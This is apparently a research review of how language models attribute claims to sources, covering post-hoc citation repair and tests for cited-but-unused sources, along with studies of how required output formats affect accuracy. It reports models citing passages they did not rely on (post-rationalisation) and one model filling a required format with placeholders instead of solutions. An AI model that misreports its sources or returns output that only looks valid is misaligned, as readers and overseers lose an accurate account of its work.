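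*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes a compromise for a commercial question-answering system. The model cites sources as it writes, and software then corrects the citations. The software splits the answer into factual points, using the citations as boundaries, and scores every retrieved document against each point. It then replaces the model's citations for each point with the same number of top-scoring documents. One version of the score weights the words shared by the point and the document at 0.8 and the document's relevance to the user's question at 0.2. Giving rare words extra weight didn't help, because words such as "yield" and "drill" mean different things in different industries.

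When auditors checked one large model's answers, about 80% of the facts that the cited documents did not confirm appeared in another document the system had retrieved. In the three other models they audited, the share ranged from 67% to 91%. Most of these errors should therefore be repairable by changing the citation, without asking the model to reason about the question again.

Word matching can't detect a good paraphrase. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by training a language model to correct the citations without changing the answer. Anthropic's research product uses a separate agent for citations, as described in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent and its subagents first search until they have enough information. The citation agent then reads the documents and the report and identifies where citations should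 go, so the research agents don't have to place citations as they work.

### Converting the finished answer

Two-pass generation lets the model answer in free text and leaves the formatting to a second call. To add attributions, the second call also needs the documents, unless the answer already marks its sources. A developer could use Anthropic's citations in the first call and enforce a schema in the second, since the two can't be combined in one call. Copying the quotations into the formatted answer with software would be safer, because a second model could alter them.

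Small models may fail at the conversion step. In *RSAT* (2026), a study of questions about tables, models first reasoned to an answer and then had to map that reasoning to table cells in JSON. They often repeated the question, wrote more prose or produced truncated output. Constrained decoding on the second call would prevent the prose but not the truncation.

Models that reason before they answer can separate the two tasks within one call. Anthropic applies the schema only to the final output, so the model can think in free text first. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning first recovered much of the lost accuracy on reasoning problems but didn't reliably improve the quality of formatted writing. Developers sometimes try to get the same effect by adding a reasoning field to the schema. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and suggests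 asking for a short explanation instead.

This weakens the case for a separate conversion call, especially with strong models. Lee and colleagues found that most of the recent closed models they tested lost little or nothing when they answered in a structured format. Fan replies that such models may have had capacity to spare, and found a small loss for Claude Opus 4.7 on competition mathematics. Even if newer models don't need free text to reason well, software still copies text more reliably than they do.

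### Delay and the plausible passage

Adding attributions in a second step takes extra time and money. According to Lee and colleagues, two-pass generation requires an additional call and roughly twice as many tokens, which may make it too slow for a system that has to respond quickly. The added time depends heavily on the method used for the second step. In Maheshwari and colleagues' tests, matching by keywords took no more than 0.014 seconds per factual point in nine cases out of ten, while asking a language model took up to 1.586 seconds. At those speeds, checking an answer with twenty points one after another would take about 0.3 seconds with keywords and 32 seconds with a language model. Their software can also run while the model is still writing.

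Citing while writing the answer also adds overhead. ReClaim's evidence often more than doubled the length of its output. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using mostly the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With retrieval, citing afterwards was slower than citing while writing on ALCE, a set of open questions (9.1 seconds per item against 6.5), but slightly faster on FEVER, a set of claims to verify (2.8 against 3.0). The slowest method on the open questions had the model reason step by step and cite as it wrote, and took about 17 seconds per item.

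Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, because doing so covered more of the relevant sources, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Their study doesn't always separate the two methods clearly. The sample prompt for their simplest post-hoc method asks for the answer and the citations in the same response, so the model has already been told to cite when it writes the answer.

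A more serious objection is that a search may find a plausible passage for a claim that the model wrote without it. The library answer contains the unsupported claim that borrowers may keep their books until the library reopens. A search would probably return "It will reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection", which is about the same library and reopening but doesn't mention books. A claim that readers could see had no source would then have an exact quotation from a real document. Maheshwari and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this because it keeps the number of citations fixed, so if the model gave an invented fact one citation, the software will too.

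Adding citations after an answer is written helps when they are missing, but can spoil an answer that already has the right ones. In a video example from *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model correctly cited the moment at 3:45 when an oscilloscope showed a current of 2 amperes. A later pass kept that citation but added three more from the first minute and a half. The paper uses the term "Citation Salad" for such results, where technical steps are tied to generic introductory frames. On a different set of videos, the same kind of pass helped by finding evidence for scene details that the first answer had left uncited.

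Supporters can reply that the search should only propose evidence. A second check can then compare the claim with the passage and leave the source empty if the support is too weak. This brings back some of the delay, since a model usually has to make that judgment. It may also mean removing claims, which is easier than supplying the correct ones that should have been there. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small research agent, repairs made the reports more faithful by dropping weak claims or citing them differently, but didn't clearly increase how much relevant material the reports covered reliably.

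The objection is also weaker against OpenAI's markers and Anthropic's feature, where the model has the documents in its context while it writes. But such a model can still post-rationalise, citing a document for a claim it didn't get from that document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tests for this by planting four words from a model's earlier answer in one of the passages and asking the question again. It then finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original claim and checks whether that sentence cites the altered passage. Looking only for the four words isn't enough, because the model tended to write the same thing again, and the words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted.

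## The case that a model's own attributions do not show what it relied on

Suppose someone gives a model an encyclopedia article and repeats the earlier question about Germany's capital. The model returns this record:

```json
{
  "claim": "Berlin is the capital of Germany.",
  "source": "article",
  "locator": "L1",
  "quote": "Berlin is the capital and largest city of Germany"
}
```

The record is schema-valid, and its quotation is exact and supports the claim. But the model still answers Berlin when asked again without the article, because it learned this in training. Sceptics suspect that many flawless records are post-rationalised, meaning that the model answers from memory and then chooses a passage to match.

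The objection applies to every design described so far. When a system adds citations after the answer, Wallat and colleagues call them unfaithful by design, because the later search has no connection to how the model produced the answer. A model that cites while it writes can also post-rationalise.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper on designing trustworthy AI systems, turns deletion into a score. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines it for a claim c and a document d as:

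score(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

If the model answers Berlin with probability 0.99 when it has the article and 0.98 when it doesn't, the score is 0.01. For the claim that the Riverside library closes on 3 March, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.01, because the model has no other way to know the date. (These numbers are invented.)

A low score shows only that the model could do without the passage. The model may have used the article when it was there and relied on memory when it wasn't. Deletion can also mislead when documents overlap. If the budget repeated the library's closing date, deleting the notice would change nothing, even if the model had copied the date from the notice.

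### Changing the source

Editing a passage to conflict with the model's memory gives a clearer result. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the question again. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it contained the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded about a fifth of the answers, which fitted neither description.

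When passages were edited to give 1866 as the founding date of the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages. When the release date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model gave the new date. The iPhone answer is false, but its citation correctly shows where the date came from.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%. These rates are lower than the sceptical argument might suggest. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

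The rates depend on details of the test. At first, Abbas and colleagues forgot to edit the passages' titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change also matters, because it is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date. For the main results, they changed dates by 18 to 40 years. When they changed dates by only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model sometimes gave the false year with a warning that it looked wrong.

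A more basic limitation is that the test only shows which source a model follows when its memory and the passage disagree. In ordinary use they usually agree, and a model that follows a conflicting passage might still answer from memory when there is no conflict. The test therefore can't measure how often ordinary answers come from memory.

It does show that the presence of a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from. The four larger models gave citations for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the claims from memory without further editing, using small models that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That would defeat a support check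 in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value and a competent checker should have rejected those claims. The result mostly shows that these checkers were bad at noticing a wrong date.

Scoring claims by removing one passage at a time did little better. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, the score identified the claim from memory 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

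All six models are small and open-weight, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. But a developer can run the same test on a commercial model, because editing a source and asking again requires no access to the model's internals. When Ozturk and Aydiner tried a source change on their own system, all five answers followed the edited source, but five answers are too few to estimate a rate.

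### Planting words in the wrong passage

An answer can come from the documents and still have the wrong citation. Wallat and colleagues tested the citations themselves. A faithful citation must name a document that influenced the statement, so they infer that adding irrelevant material to the prompt should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

They tested one model, Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The test had three steps:

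1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

The old phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 55% when the first answer had cited the document for something else, and 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it.

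The 57% is therefore the rate at which a planted phrase led to a citation in the most effective of three conditions. It is often quoted more broadly, as in *The Deterministic Horizon*, which gives it as the share of citations in current systems that models attach to answers from memory. The experiment didn't measure ordinary citations or establish that any answer came from memory. Command R+ could have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one because the words matched.

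*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* later repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, with an added comparison without the planted words, and found much lower rates. For passages that the first answer hadn't cited, planting four words moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a web-text set. The model, prompt and counting rules all differed from the original test, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

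The comparison also casts doubt on the 55% figure. When the replication planted words in passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the new answers cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%. A high rate in this condition may only reflect how the researchers chose the passages.

In one case from the replication, adding four words to a passage changed which source the model cited. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the prompt. The model may have been following its instructions, because the summary now contained those words. But a reader who followed the citation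 would find no support for the answer beyond those four words in an unrelated summary.

Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, were no more faithful, and one did slightly worse on the web text. This isn't surprising, since their rewards didn't depend on whether the model had used the passage it cited. The rewards for good evidence described earlier don't test this either, because they measure whether the evidence supports the claim or whether the citations agree with reference citations.

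Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, tested which internal activations cause a model to cite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other and measured the effect on the model's tendency to begin a citation. In one example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Copying the activation at the answer itself had less effect.

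Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model decides whether to cite largely by matching names in the document and the question, and that it can do this in parallel with answering. That would help explain why a planted name leads to a citation. Their detailed analysis covers one small model answering short factual questions from a single template, so it doesn't show that every model cites this way.

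### Comparing cited sources with measured ones

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, compared the sources that models cite with the parts of the input that affected their responses. They covered video, audio, and documents containing text and images. Their method, OmniTrace, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. For each token it writes, each of the model's attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier positions. OmniTrace works in four steps:

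1. It divides the input into units: one second of audio or video, one passage, or one image.
2. For each new token, it averages the attention weights over all the heads in the last third of the model's layers.
3. It adds up the weight on each unit over all the tokens in a sentence.
4. It labels a unit as a source if its total is at least 1.5 times the average for the other units of the same type.

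The score from the third step, for a unit U and a sentence C, is:

s(U, C) = Σ (over tokens t in C) Σ (over positions i in U) a_t(i)

where a_t(i) is the average weight on position i when the model writes token t. If four seconds of audio have scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, OmniTrace labels only the one with 0.8. Adding up the weights matters for video, where one second can occupy hundreds of positions that each receive very little. When the researchers counted only the position with the highest weight, the ranking of video seconds agreed with human annotations no better than chance.

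High attention to a unit doesn't prove that the unit affected the response, so Yan and colleagues tested for an effect separately. They kept the response fixed and replaced some units with black frames, silence or blank tokens. They measured how much less probable the response became, and subtracted the drop caused by replacing the same number of random units. In all three models and all three kinds of input, replacing the units OmniTrace ranked highest lowered the probability more than replacing random ones.

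They also compared OmniTrace with leave-one-out, which hides each unit in turn and needs 16 to 41 extra model runs per question. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the units OmniTrace picked had 96% of the effect of those leave-one-out picked on video, 77% on audio and 95% on documents, with no extra runs. On MiniCPM-o 4.5 with documents, they had only about a quarter of the effect, but training a separate weight for each attention head raised this to 96%.

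The researchers then asked the models to cite a source after each sentence that used one. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave these results:

| | Documents | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one valid citation | 82% | 38% | 31% |
| Effect of hiding OmniTrace's units, relative to hiding the same number of cited units | 1.7 times | 3.1 times | about equal |

Of the 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the prompt. Asking for citations reduced the model's accuracy on the video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. These results are strong evidence, particularly for audio, against treating the model's citations as a report of what it used.

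The evidence is weaker for documents. The figure of 1.7 is for whole responses, but per-claim attribution is closer to the sentence level. For single sentences, hiding the cited document sources had an effect of 0.349, compared with 0.376 for hiding OmniTrace's sources, although the two figures come from different sets of responses.

The other two models cited more often. The audio spans they cited again mattered less than OmniTrace's, but by a smaller margin (0.064 against 0.098 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, and 0.127 against 0.152 for Qwen3-Omni-30B). On video and documents, the sources MiniCPM-o cited mattered more than those OmniTrace chose. Asking for citations also hardly changed MiniCPM-o's video accuracy, which went from 77.0% to 75.7%. How far a model's citations reflect what it used therefore depends on the model and the kind of input.

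Hiding a unit is a form of deletion, so the test also works less well when information is repeated. Neighbouring seconds of video often contain much the same thing, so hiding one may have little effect even if the model used it. OmniTrace also needs the model's attention weights, which commercial APIs don't provide.

### When support is enough

Defenders of citations can accept all this and reply that a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true needs a source that supports it, whether or not the model relied on that source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between corroborative attributions, which name sources that support the output, and contributive attributions, which name sources that influenced it. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, but the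 distinction also applies to passages in a prompt. If a different model gave the same answer, the corroborative sources would still be valid, because support depends only on the claim and the source.

They conclude that question answering and fact checking need only corroborative attribution. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. This seems wrong for checking a fact, as the example of the library's closing date showed. A passage the model didn't use may even be better confirmation, because it agrees with the model's memory independently.

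The greater danger for someone checking a fact is selective citation. Suppose a model recommends a dose of 10 mg and cites an old guideline that fully supports it, while four newer guidelines in its prompt recommend 5 mg. Testing whether the model relied on the old guideline wouldn't necessarily help, since it may have. The reader needs to see the newer guidelines too.

Checking that a citation supports a decision isn't enough to audit how the system reached it. Suppose a council's system rejects a housing application and cites a rule requiring two years' residence. The applicant has lived there for one year, so the rule supports the rejection. But the system might have accepted the same application under a different surname. The citation would then be accurate without showing that the surname affected the decision. An auditor could discover this only by changing the surname and running the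 application again.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes how a model can cite a real and accurate authority on which its verdict doesn't depend. The study tests for this by altering the authority that the model names. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a paragraph cited for a regulatory decision should count only if removing it changes the decision. That rule is too strict when two paragraphs each justify the decision, because the decision would change only if an auditor removed both.

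Whether a model relies on the source it cites also matters when that source is updated. A hospital that replaces a dosing guideline needs the model to follow the new one. If the model has been answering from memory, its citations may appear correct until the guideline changes, and then it may give the old dose and cite the new document. The hospital can test for this in advance by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline and asking the model again. This takes one extra answer per claim, and the hospital can limit the test to a sample of claims.

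## Does asking for a fixed format make answers less accurate?

An attribution object can be exact and well supported while the answer around it is worse than the one the model would have given in prose. Supporters of free text expect this, because they think formatting competes with reasoning. Researchers can test the idea without any attributions, by asking a model the same questions in free text and in a required format:

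format cost = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in prose and 74% in JSON, the accuracy loss is 6 percentage points. A negative loss means the format helped. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether the answers they compared differed only in format.

### The dispute over the first results

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported large losses in accuracy on three reasoning tasks when models answered in JSON instead of ordinary text. The JSON had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine prompt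 wordings, with ordinary text before the arrow and JSON after it.

| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 → 89.2 | 65.4 → 77.0 | 58.2 → 65.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 → 49.3 | 56.7 → 25.2 | 20.4 → 20.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 → 23.4 | 57.7 → 56.7 | 36.6 → 49.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 28.0 | 27.0 → 15.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 → 84.2 | 56.8 → 39.0 | 49.4 → 50.5 |

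Seven of the fifteen comparisons show a loss of more than ten points, and two show a gain of that size.

The biggest loss, Claude 3 Haiku's on GSM8K, probably comes more from broken syntax than from bad arithmetic. The parser failed on 60% of its JSON responses, and the same model scored 87.0% when Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without specifying the fields. Parsing failures could also explain most of Llama-3-8B's loss on GSM8K, where they affected 23% of responses. They can't explain Llama-3-8B's 42-point loss on Last Letter, where the parser failed on only 0.15% of responses, or GPT-3.5 Turbo's losses, where it hardly ever failed.

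Tam and colleagues also tested the "JSON mode" that some providers offer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on Last Letter fell below 2%. In every response, the model wrote the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so it gave its answer before working through the problem. Developers can avoid this by requiring the `reason` field to come first.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply for .txt, a company that sells structured generation software, Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama-3-8B and found no loss of accuracy. Structured answers scored 78% on GSM8K, compared with 77% for unstructured ones. The scores were 77% and 73% on Last Letter, and 44% and 41% on Shuffled Objects. Kurt blamed the original result on unequal prompts and errors in extracting the answers.

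The complaint about prompts is convincing, at least for JSON mode. One of the Last Letter prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or list any fields.

Kurt's complaint about extraction supports his case less. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each response. On one stored set of free-text responses to Last Letter, this gave a score of 57%, while search patterns that Kurt wrote by hand gave 61%. A better extractor therefore raises the free-text score, which would make the accuracy lost to a fixed format look larger. Kurt's figures do show how much free-text scores depend on lenient extraction, since a strict search for the requested wording gave only 35%.

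Kurt's own comparison has a problem too, because on GSM8K and Last Letter the "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON and gave examples in JSON. The two conditions differed in whether software enforced the format, so the result is little evidence of whether asking for a format lowers accuracy. The differences are also small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a rise from 73% to 77% is six more correct answers.

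Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured answers were plain text. Llama-3-8B still lost almost no accuracy when answering in JSON. Its text and JSON scores were 80.0% and 79.5% on GSM8K, 74% and 78% on Last Letter, and 42.7% and 43.9% on Shuffled Objects.

Castillo then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o-mini, using OpenAI's schema feature for the structured answers. On GSM8K and Last Letter, the structured and free-text scores were within about a point of each other. On Shuffled Objects, accuracy fell from 95.1% with free text to 89.8% with structured answers when the prompt contained no worked examples, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when it contained three. OpenAI's function calling and JSON mode also lost more than 20 points on this task with examples, and Castillo couldn't close the gap by improving the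 prompts.

Worked examples usually help a model follow a format, so it is strange that they lowered the structured answers' score by 24 points. Castillo doesn't explain the drop, and the experiment can't show whether the prompt or the decoder caused it, because the schema feature changes both. But the result rules out the simple version of Kurt's reply, that structured answers do as well as free ones once someone writes a fair prompt. It also makes any single figure for the accuracy lost to formatting hard to trust, since adding three examples can multiply that loss by five.

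### Ten models and four formats

*The Format Tax* is a larger study whose design avoids most of these problems. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks. They asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and compared each with free text. For the maths, science and logic tasks, the required format had a part for reasoning followed by a part for the answer. Their prompts included a description of the format, worked examples, or both.

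They also counted a right answer even if the format around it was broken. At first they extracted the maths answers with ordinary software, but it often missed correct ones in formatted responses, for example by rejecting "10%" when the reference was "10". When they had a language model compare the answers instead, the average loss in maths accuracy from requiring a format fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring. Kurt was right to worry about extraction, although on this task the error was in the opposite direction.

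The table shows results when the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it. The JSON columns give the change from free text in percentage points, and the last column averages the change over the three tasks and all four formats.

| Model | Free text, average (%) | JSON, maths | JSON, science | JSON, logic | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −6.8 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −5.8 |
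| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −9.1 | −7.6 | −8.3 | −6.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −4.7 | −4.7 | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −6.3 | −8.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −11.9 | +0.3 | −6.1 | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −1.0 | −14.1 | +8.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −1.5 | −4.9 | −11.3 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | −0.5 | +1.2 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
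| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.5 |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, but not on every task. To decide which differences were more than luck, Lee and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right only in free text and those it got right only in the required format. They made 144 comparisons, one for every combination of open-weight model, task and format, with and without enforcement. The difference was statistically significant in 76 of them, compared with about seven expected by chance, and 72 of the 76 were losses. Forty of these significant losses were in maths and 26 in logic. Only six were in science, perhaps partly because a test with 198 questions can miss a loss that a test with 500 would detect.

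Averaged over models, the formats reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Their ranking varied by model and task, and none was consistently the safest. Describing the format more fully or adding examples didn't remove most of the loss.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it by comparing the open-weight models' answers with and without the mask, using prompts that described the format and gave examples. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. The effect appeared with the request alone in 36 of these, and only with the mask on in the other three. The request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6.

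They conclude from these figures that a better decoder wouldn't fix most of the problem. This holds on average, but their maths results look different for JSON, the format that most attribution schemas use. Across the six open-weight models and all the prompts, the average loss in maths was 6.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0 when software also enforced it.

The newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did about as well when asked for a fixed format as in free text, and two of them did much better on some of the logic puzzles. These are the small or cheap models in their families, so a model doesn't seem to need to be very large to stay accurate in a requested format. Their makers don't publish enough about training for outsiders to know what makes this possible.

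GPT-5.4-nano still did much worse when software enforced XML. Its maths score fell by 59 points to 29.5%, but by less than three points when the prompt only asked for XML. The score fell by 29 points with enforced LaTeX and did not fall with enforced JSON. The model had stopped solving the problems and instead filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The output satisfied the grammar, so a validator would have passed it. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and enforcement. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON. A developer who invents an XML-like syntax for attributions and enforces it could have the same problem and would notice it only by reading the answers.

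### How a format changes the reasoning

Lee and colleagues propose that a format request compresses or redirects the reasoning the model writes out. A model without a separate thinking phase solves a problem by writing down the steps, using the earlier ones to produce the next. If the format makes it write fewer steps, it has less to work from.

The evidence comes from about 110,000 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same question once in free text and once in the required format. In 71% of the pairs the formatted answer was shorter, and the median formatted answer had 162 fewer tokens. Without enforcement of the format, about 24% of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong in the required format. These reversals were rarest when the two answers had similar lengths, and their rate exceeded 40% when the formatted answer was much shorter or much longer.

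The 24% figure overstates the loss of accuracy. Average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so many wrong answers must also have become right under the format. Some reversals would probably have happened even if the model had answered twice in free text, because it chose its words at random and answered each question only once. The link with length is only a correlation. A hard question might both confuse the model and lead to answers of very different lengths.

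The cases where a format helped are better evidence that it can redirect reasoning. On the logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-text answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and its early mistakes led to later ones. The JSON format had a field for reasoning but no obvious place for a table, so the model went through the clues in order and scored 8 points higher. Olmo 3.1 32B improved because the format made it write some reasoning, while 16% of its free-text answers to the puzzles were guesses without any. SmolLM3-3B's gains in science are even weaker evidence, since its free-text score was below what random guessing would give.

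A format can also remove the reasoning. Fan gave GPT-4o 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths dataset. It solved 56% when it reasoned in free text, 59% when the JSON included a field for reasoning, and 17% when the JSON had room only for the answer. GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 10% when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, because it then wrote only the call's arguments.

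The attribution schema in the library example has no field where the model can work out an answer. Suppose someone asks how long the Riverside library will be closed if the inspection goes well. The notice gives only the dates, 3 March and 14 April, so the model has to calculate the answer, six weeks. A model that thinks before it answers can do this first, but one without a thinking phase must write the answer straight into the `claim` field and may get it wrong.

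### Reasoning before formatting

If the format reduces accuracy by interfering with reasoning, the model should do better when it reasons first. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the open-weight models and compared the results with answers written directly in the required format.

| Remedy | Significantly better | Significantly worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass generation | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 28 of 72 |
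| Thinking before answering | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 | 18 of 72 |

Two-pass generation is the safer choice, but the second call sometimes does more than convert the first answer. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored about 7 points higher on the science questions after conversion than in free text. Conversion alone can't make a wrong answer right, so the second call must sometimes have changed the answer or picked one where the first was unclear. This helps on a multiple-choice test but is a risk in a cited answer, because the second call might change a claim and leave the old attribution attached to it.

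The figures for thinking mix two effects, because thinking also changes how accurate these models are in free text. It raised Nemotron 3 Nano's free-text score in maths from 71.7% to 91.6%, but lowered Olmo 3 7B's on the logic puzzles from 69.3% to 51.7%. A fairer comparison is between formatted and free-text answers when the model thinks in both cases. Most of the accuracy lost to formatting on the reasoning tasks disappears in that comparison too. Eight of the eleven cases in which thinking made results worse were on logic puzzles.

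Thinking didn't help on writing tasks. Lee and colleagues asked for these tasks in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, and had GPT-5.2 judge the results. Qwen3-8B's quality score fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. Removing the markup before judging raised the score only a little, so the judge's reaction to the markup explains little of the drop. For Qwen3-32B the loss was 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 with it, but only 0.5 with two-pass generation and no thinking. Planning in advance apparently doesn't prevent the loss when the model still has to write its sentences inside the markup. The test used only LaTeX, so it doesn't show whether prose inside JSON fields also gets worse.

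Two other experiments support the idea that timing matters more than syntax. Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer, and scores were almost the same as for free text. Nguyen and colleagues let six small Qwen models reason freely on the Last Letter task and then state the answer in plain text or JSON. With identical reasoning and no format enforcement, the JSON answers were more accurate for all six models, by 2.7 to 6.6 points. Using JSON after the reasoning may have helped the models state their answers clearly.

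### Larger and newer models

Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters and commercial models that were not their makers' strongest. Fan tested somewhat stronger models. Fan's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are less reassuring than Lee and colleagues' results, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more reassuring.

On the same 100 maths problems in Fan's study, Sonnet scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Haiku scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku, but they used easier maths problems, a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Fan's schema took 1,774 characters to describe and asked for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of each step. Fan also stopped the output at 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached this limit in 49% of its JSON answers.

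When Fan raised the token limit to 8,192, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, so most of its loss had come from reaching the lower limit. With a single reasoning field, it lost nothing even at the lower limit. GPT-4o-mini is a clearer case of the format interfering with answers, because its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though it never reached the limit, and raising the limit didn't help.

Sonnet's score of 93% with the long schema may be less reliable than it looks. When Fan later repeated the test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores with free text and simpler schemas stayed the same. Fan thinks something had changed in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure. Fan may be right, but a customer using the long schema that week would still have received less accurate answers.

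Claude Opus 4.7 was the strongest model Fan tested. On 133 problems from a high-school maths competition, its accuracy was 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the counts were 17 and 9. Chance could produce either difference. Pooling the two sets gives a statistically significant result, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data. With extended thinking, the JSON score on the competition problems rose to 94.7%. If a fixed format makes models this strong less accurate, the loss is a few points on very hard questions, and thinking reduces it.

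Other evidence also points to small effects. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Fan, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used methods for separating causes from coincidences and found that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Asking for a fixed format can change a model's answers without making them less accurate. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, prompts with no wrong answer, such as "Name a tree". When told to "Pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" in 41% of ordinary replies and 64% of replies when the prompt also asked for JSON, while the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The prompt requested JSON, but nothing enforced it. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in chat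 and always said it in JSON.

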